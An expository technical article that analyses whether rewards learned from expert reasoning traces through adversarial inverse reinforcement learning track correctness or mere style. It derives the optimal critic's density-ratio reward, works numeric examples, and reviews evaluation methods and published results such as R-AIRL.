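# Testing whether rewards learned from expert reasoning measure correctness or style

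## How a reward is learned from expert traces, and how style gets into it

Reinforcement learning has given language models much of their ability to work through a problem before answering. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Many fields have no such checker but do have experts' worked solutions, and researchers have started to fit rewards to those solutions. Such a reward may measure how closely a solution resembles the experts' writing, in which case a model trained against it learns to write like the experts without reasoning any better.

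Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them and packs the rest in bags of four. How many bags does the baker fill? A teacher might write: "48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 12 left. 12 ÷ 4 = 3." The written steps before the answer are a *reasoning trace*. This one is an *expert trace* because an expert wrote it as a demonstration. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, also allows the expert to be a stronger language model. The *policy* is the language model in training, which produces its own traces. On the same problem it might begin "Okay, let's figure this out! First we need to know how many rolls the baker sold" and go on for a paragraph, sometimes reaching 3 and sometimes not. A *learned reward* is a model, fitted to data, that gives a trace or its steps a numerical score.

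The baker problem doesn't need a learned reward, because a program can compare the answer with 3. That makes it a *verifiable problem*, and verifiable problems matter here mainly because researchers can use them to find out what a learned reward measures. Learned rewards are needed for tasks that a program can't easily check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, where the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) adds experimental protocols and literature reviews, where an expert may recognize a good one at a glance but be unable to write down the rule.

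The other ways of training in these fields also have drawbacks. Collecting human preferences takes time and money. A fixed model used as a judge needs a rubric, and a policy optimised against its scores can come to exploit them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to predict the expert's text word by word, but it never scores the policy's own attempts. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model therefore has no guidance when its reasoning departs from the demonstrations.

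### The training loop

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator does well by that reward. Most work that applies it to reasoning builds on the adversarial version, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) developed for simulated control tasks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This version adds a second model, a classifier called the *critic* (also called a discriminator or a judge). With reasoning traces, the training loop works as follows.

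1. Collect expert traces for a set of problems.
2. Sample traces from the current policy.
3. Train the critic to tell the two sets apart. For a trace y it outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that y came from the expert and not from the policy.
4. Convert that probability into a reward, r(y) = log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)).
5. Update the policy, with any reinforcement learning method, so that traces with a high reward become more likely.
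6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

The formula in step 4 is the critic's logit. Using natural logarithms, it is zero when the critic assigns equal probability to the expert and the policy, about +2.2 when it assigns 90% to the expert, and about −2.2 when it assigns 90% to the policy. Fanconi and colleagues applied the scheme to language models. Their critic outputs a probability at each token, the word fragment that language models read and write, so it can score a trace piece by piece. To update the policy, they sample a group of traces for one problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Their full method, R-AIRL, also changes the labels in the critic's training data.

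Other methods in the family compare expert and policy text without a classifier. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises the reward on an expert's response and lowers it on the policy's response to the same prompt. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise alternates between fitting the reward to demonstrations and fitting the policy to the reward. In all of these methods, the reward is trained on the difference between expert text and policy text, with no indication of which differences matter.

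### What the critic's score amounts to

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) derived a simple form for the best possible critic, where a generator produces images and the critic separates them from real ones. The result carries over to certain inverse reinforcement learning methods, because *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) showed that they are mathematically equivalent to training a generator against a critic in this way.

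Write p_E(y) for the probability that the expert produces trace y and p_policy(y) for the probability that the policy does. With equal numbers of both in its training data, the critic maximises

$$\sum_y \left[\, p_E(y)\,\log D(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)\,\log(1 - D(y)) \,\right].$$

If the critic is free to choose any value for each trace, it can maximise each term of the sum separately. For one trace the term has the form a log D + b log(1 − D). Its slope is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero at D = a/(a + b), and that point is a maximum. So the optimal critic is

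$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

Put this into the reward formula and the denominators cancel:

$$r(y) = \log D^*(y) - \log(1 - D^*(y)) = \log \frac{p_E(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

The reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trace is to come from the expert than from the policy. The formula has no term for correctness, so a correct step raises the reward only to the extent that correct steps are more common in expert traces than in the policy's. Anything else that is more common in expert traces also raises it, such as short lines, a particular way of writing fractions, or skipping the subtraction. This includes any mistake that experts make more often than the policy does.

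The average of this reward over the policy's own traces is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the expert, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Maximising this average therefore pushes the policy towards everything the expert does. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the corresponding point about the original algorithm, which in effect minimises that divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's.

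Fu and colleagues wrote that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-defined because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The teacher's solution to the baker problem, for example, is consistent with wanting to get the sum right and with wanting to sound like a teacher. In their control tasks, the simplest form of the learned reward sometimes just encouraged mimicry of the expert, and failed when they changed the environment. They also noted that once training converges, the policy and the expert are indistinguishable, so an ordinary critic outputs one half everywhere and the reward is zero for every trace. They therefore built the policy's own probability into the critic, so that a separate score remains. For text, though, the simplest form of that score is log p_E(y), which measures how typical the trace is of the expert, including its style.

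### A worked example with numbers

Suppose a trace has only two features, its style and whether it is correct, and that the two are independent within each source. Expert traces are in the experts' style 95% of the time and correct 90% of the time. Policy traces are in the experts' style 5% of the time and correct 60% of the time. Because of the independence, the reward is a sum of one term for style and one for correctness:

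- expert style adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the policy's style adds log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94;
- a correct trace gains log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41, and a wrong one log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39.

| Trace | Share of expert traces | Share of policy traces | D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, expert style | 85.5% | 3% | 0.97 | +3.35 |
| Wrong, expert style | 9.5% | 2% | 0.83 | +1.56 |
| Right, policy style | 4.5% | 57% | 0.07 | −2.54 |
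| Wrong, policy style | 0.5% | 38% | 0.01 | −4.33 |

In the baker problem, "48 × 3/4 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = 9." is wrong because it counts bags for the rolls the baker sold. It is in the teacher's style, though, and scores 2.94 − 1.39 = +1.56 (the terms are rounded). The policy's chatty paragraph correctly arrives at 3 but scores −2.94 + 0.41 = −2.54, so anyone using this reward to choose between the two would pick the wrong answer. Switching to the teacher's style adds 5.89 points, while switching from a wrong answer to a right one adds 1.79. The policy starts with an average reward of −2.96, and nearly nine tenths of what it could gain comes from style.

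This critic is optimal, and correctness does affect its score. Style dominates the score because it better predicts who wrote the trace.

The balance also depends on how accurate the policy already is. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, correctness adds only 0.46 points, while style still adds 5.89. At 95%, above the experts' 90%, a wrong trace scores 0.75 points more than a right one in the same style, because errors are now more common in the experts' traces than in the policy's. This could realistically happen when a strong model trains on human solutions to easy problems.

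A 95-to-5 split in style may be too mild for ordinary prose. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier identified with 98% accuracy which of ten language models had written a passage. Another, choosing among seven models and a human class, correctly labelled every human paragraph in its test set. Rewriting the passages in a different style cut the accuracy of identifying the model to 29% among seven, so most of that evidence was stylistic. Reasoning traces also contain stylistic marks of their source. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that "wait" and "maybe" are frequent in the output of a model that learned from another model's traces and almost absent from the output of one trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn that a critic working on raw text can rely on any statistical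 difference, including verbosity, word choice and formatting.

### Style and two kinds of correctness

The example does not separate two kinds of correctness. *Answer correctness* is whether the final answer is right. *Reasoning correctness* is whether the steps are valid and support the answer. "The baker sold three quarters, so 3 bags" gives the right answer without valid steps to support it. "36 sold, 12 left, 12 ÷ 4 = 4" has a sound plan and two correct steps, but the final division is wrong.

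Neither mismatch between answer and reasoning is rare. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as judge to count traces that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. These made up 26% of traces on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and 20% on MATH, an easier set, before a change of training method cut the shares to 11% and 7%. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models reasoned better after training on traces that all ended in a wrong answer, partly because such traces often still contain valid steps. An automatic checker checks only the answer, so a learned reward that agrees with it may still not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

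*Style* means the features of a trace, such as wording, layout and length, that a rewrite could change while leaving every inference and the answer intact. The teacher's terse equations and the policy's paragraph differ only in style if both multiply, subtract and divide in the same order. A solver who notices that one quarter of the rolls remain and goes straight to 48 ÷ 4 = 12 has reasoned differently but equally well, and a critic can detect that difference too. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers identified the source model about as well after another model had paraphrased or translated the text. Summarising the text lowered their accuracy by more than 38%, but they still did far better than chance. Some signs of which model wrote a text are therefore in its choice of content, which is neither style as defined here nor correctness.

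Habits such as checking one's work are hard to classify because they are partly style and partly reasoning. Checking can improve reasoning. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), where a trace checked a nearby step and explicitly corrected it, step correctness rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps were more likely than the originals to feed into the right final answer (20% against 5%). But the wording of checking is also easy to copy. *ReflCtrl* (2025) finds reflective steps by searching for phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and confirms the labels with a model judge. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also goes by wording, counting a step as reflection if it contains explicit language about monitoring or revising the model's own reasoning. Plenty of checking changes nothing. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes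 reflections that only affirm the preceding steps, some of them after the model has already given the correct answer.

A workable rule is to split the habit of checking into reasoning and style. "3 bags of 4 make 12, and 12 + 36 = 48" is reasoning, because it could have exposed an error. The words "let me double-check" in front of it are style, and so is "yes, that looks right" with no calculation behind it. The density ratio does not separate the two. If 40% of expert traces contain a check and 10% of policy traces do, a critic that detects only the phrase adds log 4 = 1.39 points for it, whether or not any checking took place. The rule leaves some cases open, such as a check that repeats the same calculation in the same way. It could catch a slip but not a misreading of the problem, and reasonable people will classify it differently. Whoever tests a reward has to settle such cases before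 looking at the scores.

### Two properties a good reward needs

With these definitions it is possible to state what a reward for reasoning ought to do.

The first property is invariance: two traces for the same problem that differ only in style should get equal or nearly equal rewards. The second is sensitivity, which means that breaking the reasoning in a trace without changing its style should lower the reward.

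Neither sensitivity to errors nor invariance to style is much use alone. A reward that gives every trace the same score is perfectly invariant but can't detect errors. The optimal critic in the example is sensitive, since an error lowers a trace's score by 1.79 points in either style. But a change of style shifts the score by 5.89 points, so the critic still ranks a wrong answer in the favored style above a right answer in the other. Real rewards will change a little under any rewrite, so an error has to lower the score by more than a change of style shifts it. In the example, the effect of an error is less than a third as large as the effect of style.

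The reward should be sensitive to errors in the reasoning as well as in the answer. A reward that falls only when the last line is wrong would give full marks to "three quarters, so 3 bags", which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Both properties apply equally to a *process reward model*, a model that scores each step of a trace and that developers usually train on labels of step correctness or eventual success. The density-ratio argument does not apply to it, because its labels are meant to track correctness. If it responds to style, the cause is its data or its limits, not its objective. Results on such models help show what is easy or hard for classifiers of reasoning, but if one of them passes a test, that does not show that a reward learned from demonstrations would also pass.

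### What the theory leaves open

The derivation assumes a critic that can represent any function and has converged on the true probabilities. Under that assumption, the loop does better than the example suggests. When a penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point, the best policy is found by multiplying the starting probability of each trace by exp(r/β) and rescaling. This is a standard result, which Cai and colleagues use in their own method. With r = log(p_E/p_policy) and β = 1, the policy's own probability cancels and the new policy is exactly the expert. In the example, the new policy copies the expert's correctness as well as its style, so accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and style from 5% to 95%.

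A critic that cannot distinguish right traces from wrong ones, perhaps because it cannot check the steps, can at best compare how often the style appears. Its reward is then +2.94 for a trace with the style and −2.94 for one without it. The same update again raises the share of traces with the style from 5% to 95%, while accuracy stays at 60%.

Damani and colleagues observed something close to this second case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 human-written fixes as demonstrations. When the critic's output was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its accuracy did not improve. When they multiplied the critic's output by the result of unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Their explanation is that the size of an edit is directly visible in a demonstration, while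 correctness is only implicit. They reason that if correctness had been easy to learn, the critic would have worked as a correctness checker.

Bou and colleagues got the opposite result. Their critic, too, was trained only to tell reference answers from generated ones, and its probability was the policy's only reward. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, the policy reached 95% accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter critic, compared with 94% with a true checker and 0.5% with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. With a smaller critic of 0.6 billion parameters, it reached 86%. On a task that asks for a small program to hit a target number, the policy reached 72% with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, 88% with a 32-billion-parameter critic, and 86% with the checker.

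They suggest that continued training of the critic acts as a curriculum, and the example's arithmetic supports this. Once 95% of the policy's traces are in the experts' style, the style term is log(0.95/0.95) = 0, so correctness is the only remaining signal for a critic that can detect it. A critic frozen after the first round continues to award 5.89 points for style, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward later to rank traces.

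In both experiments, the critic scored final outputs without seeing the reasoning traces, so neither directly tests a reward for reasoning. The product of two four-digit numbers leaves almost no room for style, as Bou and colleagues say of their answer formats, whereas a repaired program leaves a good deal. A written chain of reasoning leaves even more, so rewards on traces are probably closer to the bug-fixing case, though a large enough critic might overcome that. Fanconi and colleagues also write that simply contrasting expert traces with policy traces encourages the critic to rely on style, and they list overfitting to superficial cues among the limitations of learned rewards. The density ratio shows that an optimal critic can still reward style over correctness, but not whether a particular critic will. That depends on what the critic can read, how far apart the two sources are and when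 training stopped.

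## Correlating the reward with correctness on held-out problems

The simplest test of a learned reward is whether it scores traces with right answers higher than traces with wrong ones, on problems where a program can check the answers. A reward that fails this test is no use for ranking solutions, at least on problems of that kind. Passing doesn't prove that the reward measures correctness, because a reward that mostly measures style can also pass.

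### The procedure

1. Choose verifiable problems that played no part in training the reward or the policy. A critic that has already seen the expert's solution to a problem may simply recognise it.
2. Sample several traces per problem from one policy (16 is common), with enough randomness that some come out right and others wrong.
3. Score every trace with the reward.
4. Check every final answer with the program.
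5. Compare the scores of right and wrong traces for the same problem, and average the result over problems.

When the reward scores each token or step, the tester must choose how to combine those scores into one in step 3. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the best rule depends on the training labels. The last step's score worked best for process reward models trained on estimates of eventual success, while the product or minimum of the step scores did better for those trained on human or model judgements of each step. Fanconi and colleagues average the token scores, giving later tokens more weight. A plain sum would favour long traces whenever the typical token scores above zero. Trying several rules and reporting the best one overstates the agreement, so the tester should fix the rule beforehand.

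### Four measures of agreement

*Pearson correlation* codes a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measures the strength and direction of the linear relationship between this variable and the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its main drawback here is that it depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose right and wrong traces have bell-shaped score distributions of equal spread, with means one standard deviation apart. The correlation is 0.45 if half the traces are right, but only 0.21 if 95% are, so correlations from an easy problem set and a hard one are not comparable.

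*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 50% on average. In the bell-curve case, AUROC is 76% regardless of the share of correct answers. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether they run from 0 to 1 or from −5 to 5.

*Calibration error* applies when the critic outputs a probability. The tester sorts traces into bins by that probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A critic with a low calibration error may still rank traces poorly. For example, if a policy is right 60% of the time and the critic outputs 60% for every trace, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 50%.

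*Best-of-N gain* is the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring of N traces for each problem, called best-of-N reranking, minus the accuracy of choosing a trace at random. It depends on the policy as well as the reward, because no reward can improve accuracy on a problem where all N traces give the same answer. The share of problems with at least one correct trace is the highest accuracy any reranker could reach, and it should be reported next to the gain.

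For training and reranking, the order of traces within each problem matters most. R-AIRL's policy update compares each trace only with others for the same problem, so a reward that is badly calibrated but orders each problem's traces correctly can still train a policy. Calibration matters more for setting a threshold, for example to decide which solutions to send to a human.

### Why the comparison belongs within a problem

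A reward can correlate with correctness across solutions pooled from many problems without distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same problem. This can happen if the reward gives high scores to any solution of a short problem and low scores to any solution of a long one, because short problems tend to be easier and more of their solutions are right.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 90% when the responses are pooled, but 50% within each question.

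A formula from Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, accounts for the gap. AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong trace, and each pair comes either from the same problem or from two different ones. So

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs are from the same question, and the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. Larger test sets make this worse. With M problems and equally many traces for each, λ is at most 1/M, so in a test with 1,000 problems at least 99.9% of the pairs compare solutions to different problems.

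The effect is large in real data, although the studies that measured it did not test learned rewards. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was right from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution itself. The pooled AUROC was 87%. Bulut also rebuilt a published classifier that predicts success from a model's internal activations after four tokens. Its AUROC was 85% when pooled and 49.6% within problems. For AI agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor with access only to task difficulty reached 94.5% pooled and exactly 50% within tasks. Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of the pattern in how certain a model is of its own tokens. In all five models and under all four definitions of certainty, certainty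 was better at identifying easy questions than at identifying the right responses to a given question.

A learned reward takes both the problem and the trace as input, so it could reflect difficulty in the same way. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models for comparing responses to different prompts, checks for this directly by giving the reward model the same generic reply to every prompt and correlating those scores with the average rewards of real replies. A high correlation means much of the score depends on the prompt alone. The study also confirmed numerically, on 378 prompts, that adding a separate constant to the scores for each prompt does not change how replies to the same prompt are ranked. Such constants can still change a pooled AUROC substantially.

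Comparing traces within each problem discards data, because a problem whose traces are all right or all wrong has no pairs of right and wrong traces to compare. Zhou and colleagues leave these problems out and average the rest equally. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 traces will be right in 44% of samples. With a strong policy and an easy benchmark, the test may therefore include only the harder problems, and the result applies only to those.

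### Results for a reward learned from demonstrations

The most detailed results come from R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. The reward for one model, Llama3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.30 with correctness and a weaker correlation with features of format. The correlations with correctness are modest, accounting for 7% to 9% of the variance in the scores. Rewards built on Qwen models separated right from wrong traces less well, and reranking with them brought no significant gain.

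The 2026 version has better results, but its reward is learned from more than the difference between expert and policy text. The critic is also trained to treat a policy trace as a good example if its final answer matches the expert's. This amounts to a correctness label whenever the expert is right, and without it, AUROC was much lower in a trial on a smaller model. The table below gives AUROC and then calibration error, both in percent. MedReason consists of medical exam questions and MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and language models wrote the demonstrations for both. A sparse reward scores only the last token, an interval reward every fifteenth token, and a dense reward every token.

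| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MedReason | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sparse | 69.9 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 15.8 | 70.9 / 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Interval | 70.1 / 7.5 | 71.0 / 9.7 | 68.0 / 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 71.4 / 45.2 | 70.4 / 15.5 | 60.2 / 41.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Sparse | 75.0 / 2.4 | 82.2 / 14.1 | 68.7 / 9.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Interval | 81.8 / 8.7 | 85.1 / 6.5 | 70.8 / 39.7 |
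| Llama3.1-8B | Dense | 75.9 / 27.2 | 86.0 / 10.9 | 60.2 / 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sparse | 84.1 / 6.8 | 73.9 / 11.0 | 86.8 / 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Interval | 78.3 / 13.5 | 74.8 / 3.2 | 84.2 / 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 78.3 / 7.3 | 73.3 / 8.1 | 75.0 / 18.6 |

The AUROCs range from 60% to 87%, so every reward ranks traces better than chance, but no model is best on all three datasets. Calibration varies almost independently of ranking. On GSM8K, the sparse and dense rewards for Qwen2.5-7B rank traces about equally well (70% and 71%), but their calibration errors are 8% and 45%, so the dense reward's probabilities are poor estimates of how likely a trace is to be correct.

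The table gives one AUROC for each combination, with no breakdown by problem, so some of the agreement between reward and correctness may come from easy problems scoring higher. Reranking is better evidence here because it compares only traces for the same problem. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from each trained policy, and choosing a trace by reward beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The exception was the sparse reward for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, which did one point worse than random choice.

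The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Training against that reward had left the policy with only 38.4% accuracy, so there was a lot of room to improve. Reranking raised accuracy to 55.7%, still well below the 70.1% that the same model reached with supervised fine-tuning alone. Most other gains were between 1 and 6 points. The 95% intervals for the random and reward-guided picks don't overlap in only about a third of the settings. A paired comparison would probably find more of the gains significant, since both figures come from the same problems. Gains in 26 of 27 settings are also unlikely to be due to chance, even though the settings share problems and models.

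The dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B on MedReason has a respectable AUROC of 70.4%, but reranking with it added only 0.1 points. This would happen if the reward had mostly learned which questions are easy, or if the policy's 16 traces nearly always agreed, so that reranking could rarely change the answer. The AUROC within problems, together with the share of problems where at least one trace was right, would show which explanation is right.

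Fanconi and colleagues also report a t-statistic of 87.43 for the difference in average reward between right and wrong traces, for Qwen3-4B with the interval reward on MMLU-Pro. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ traces,

$$t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}},$$

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC of 84.2% in that setting corresponds to a d of about 1.4. That is a large difference, but with 150 traces it would give a t of only about 9. It takes around 15,000 traces to reach 87. With that many, even a d of 0.1, equivalent to an AUROC of 53%, would give a t of about 6 and a p-value below 0.001. The test also treats the traces as independent, which traces for the same problem are not. The AUROC is therefore the more useful number.

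A random pick is an easy baseline to beat. With 16 traces and short answers, the most common answer is another baseline that needs no reward. Fanconi and colleagues compared the reward with this majority vote on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, using traces from models trained by supervised fine-tuning. With two traces, a majority vote is hardly better than a random pick, and the reward improved the result by up to 6.4 points. With 16 traces, the majority vote beat the reward alone in 13 of 18 settings. Weighting each vote by the reward was usually best, but it beat the plain vote by at most about two points.

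So the reward contains some information that the vote does not, but not much. Even a modest signal could be useful on tasks such as an essay or a research plan, where there is no common answer to count. However, accuracy under weighted voting is a poor measure of the reward itself. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only right response scores 2. The reward ranks the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2.

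### How a reward for style can pass

The critic in the baker example gives style about three times the weight of correctness (5.89 points against 1.79), yet the test rates it highly. Among the policy's traces, style and correctness are independent and their contributions to the variance of the reward add up:

- style contributes 5.89² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.65;
- correctness contributes 1.79² × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.77.

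The correlation with correctness is the square root of 0.77/(1.65 + 0.77), or about 0.56. That is nearly twice the correlation in the first R-AIRL paper. The AUROC is 95%, higher than any in the table above.

The reward does so well because only 5% of the policy's traces are in the experts' style. In most pairs, both traces are in the policy's own style, and correctness decides which one scores higher. The reward goes wrong only when a right trace in the policy's style meets a wrong trace in the experts' style, which happens in 4.75% of pairs. If the policy wrote in the experts' style more or less often, the same reward would get quite different results:

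| Policy traces in expert style | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with style | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.96 | 75% |

The first row is relevant to the finding that R-AIRL's reward correlated less with format than with correctness. A feature that hardly varies in the test set cannot correlate strongly with anything. If nearly all of a policy's traces follow the format specified in its prompt, a low correlation with format gives little evidence of how the reward would score a trace that didn't. The last row shows that if training moved the policy towards the experts' style while the reward stayed fixed, the correlation measured before training would no longer hold.

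If best-of-N accuracy falls as N grows, the reward may be favoring something other than correctness. In the example, a random pick is right 60% of the time. Picking the best of four traces by reward raises this to 91%, but with 16 traces it falls to 83%, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong trace in the experts' style, which scores higher than every right trace in the policy's style. One R-AIRL result is similar. For the sparse Llama3.1-8B reward on MMLU-Pro, the gain over a random pick shrank steadily from 2.8 points with two traces to 1.4 with eight and −0.2 with 16, while the gain from majority voting grew from 0.6 to 7.6. This reward seems to rank some traces highest for a reason other than correctness. That reason may not be style, and differences this small could partly be noise.

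### Controlling for style

A natural improvement is to measure style features, such as length, layout and the frequency of words like "wait", and to account for them. The tester can compare only traces that match on these features, or fit a regression:

reward = constant for the problem + b × correct + c × style + remainder.

The regression is more informative if the tester looks at both coefficients. In the baker example, b is 1.79 and c is 5.89 for every mix of styles in the table. The more common statistic, the partial correlation between reward and correctness with style held fixed, would be 1. It correctly shows that the reward responds to correctness when style does not vary, but it does not show that style has the larger effect.

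Controlling for style also exposes a worse kind of reward, from a critic that scores only style and cannot detect correctness. Suppose half of the policy's traces are in the experts' style, and 80% of those are correct, against 40% of the rest. This could easily happen if the policy writes more tidily when its reasoning is correct. The critic's scores then have a correlation of 0.41 with correctness and an AUROC of 71%, about the same as for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Comparing traces within a problem does not remove the correlation if style and correctness are linked there too, but controlling for style reduces it to zero.

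That works only if the tester measures the right feature. If the critic responds to a turn of phrase but the tester controls for length and layout, the 0.41 may barely fall, and the tester may mistake it for sensitivity to reasoning. Nobody can list every feature a language model might use, and classifiers can still identify a text's source after paraphrasing has removed the obvious ones. Adding more controls can also remove some of the signal the tester is looking for, because length and the habit of checking are partly consequences of how the reasoning went.

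### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

All the measures so far use the final answer to decide which traces are good. A reward would therefore score lower if it ranked "three quarters, so 3 bags" below the sound solution with a slip in its last division.

Measuring a reward against final answers penalizes it for correctly scoring flawed reasoning low when the answer is right. Suppose all the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones rest on flawed reasoning, and a reward gives every sound trace the same high score and every flawed trace the same low one. Its AUROC against the correctness of the answers is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A reward that only checks the last line against the correct answer gets 100%.

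*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by how the answer comes out right, based on the outputs of a model trained on answer correctness:

- The error makes no difference to what the question asks. The solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|.
- The solver applies a rule without checking its conditions, and the result happens to hold anyway.
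- The method is unsound, but gives the right number by coincidence.
- After some confused steps, the correct expression simply appears. The study calls this a "miracle step", and memorised answers are one of the explanations it considers.

Zhang and colleagues show how this affects the evaluation of process reward models. The problem lies in the measure, so it also affects rewards learned from demonstrations. They checked right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand and found reasoning errors in a substantial share, which grew with the difficulty of the problems. They then trained process reward models on three kinds of step label. The first counts a step as good if any of several continuations from it reaches the right answer, the second uses a language model's judgement of the step, and the third uses a human's. They compared the models' accuracy in best-of-8 reranking with their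 scores for finding the first wrong step in a solution, or recognising that there is none.

| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuations succeed | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy and error detection rank the three models in opposite orders, so choosing a reward by its best-of-8 accuracy would select the one that is worst at detecting bad steps. The models differ only slightly in best-of-8 accuracy but much more in error detection. A majority vote over the same eight traces scores 66.2%, higher than all three models.

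Zhang and colleagues also collected 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Existing open process reward models located the error in 4% to 38% of them, averaged over four problem sets, while the two models they released managed 54% and 58%. Only seven of the 521 solutions came from GSM8K, so a reward can do very well there without handling such cases. In four of the models they examined, the final step, which usually states the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. This share is easy to compute for any reward that scores each step, and a high share suggests that the reward depends mainly on the answer.

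Sometimes the trace has little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, using a checker's verdict on the answer as the reward. They measured the causal importance and sufficiency of the model's traces before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the trace short at each point, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer differed from its probability with the full trace. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and asked a second model to solve the puzzle from what was left, once with the question and once without. The trace counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

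Training improved accuracy overall, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended low, it did about as well as before. On the others, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher when the model was trained with traces. Neither measure shows whether the steps are valid, since a trace can affect the answer and still contain errors. But the result matters for choosing test problems. If the policy can answer a problem just as well without a trace, the correctness of its answer is not evidence about the trace, so a reward's agreement with that correctness is not evidence about how well the reward measures the quality of reasoning. Testers can screen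 out such problems by having the policy answer without a trace and keeping only the problems on which its accuracy drops.

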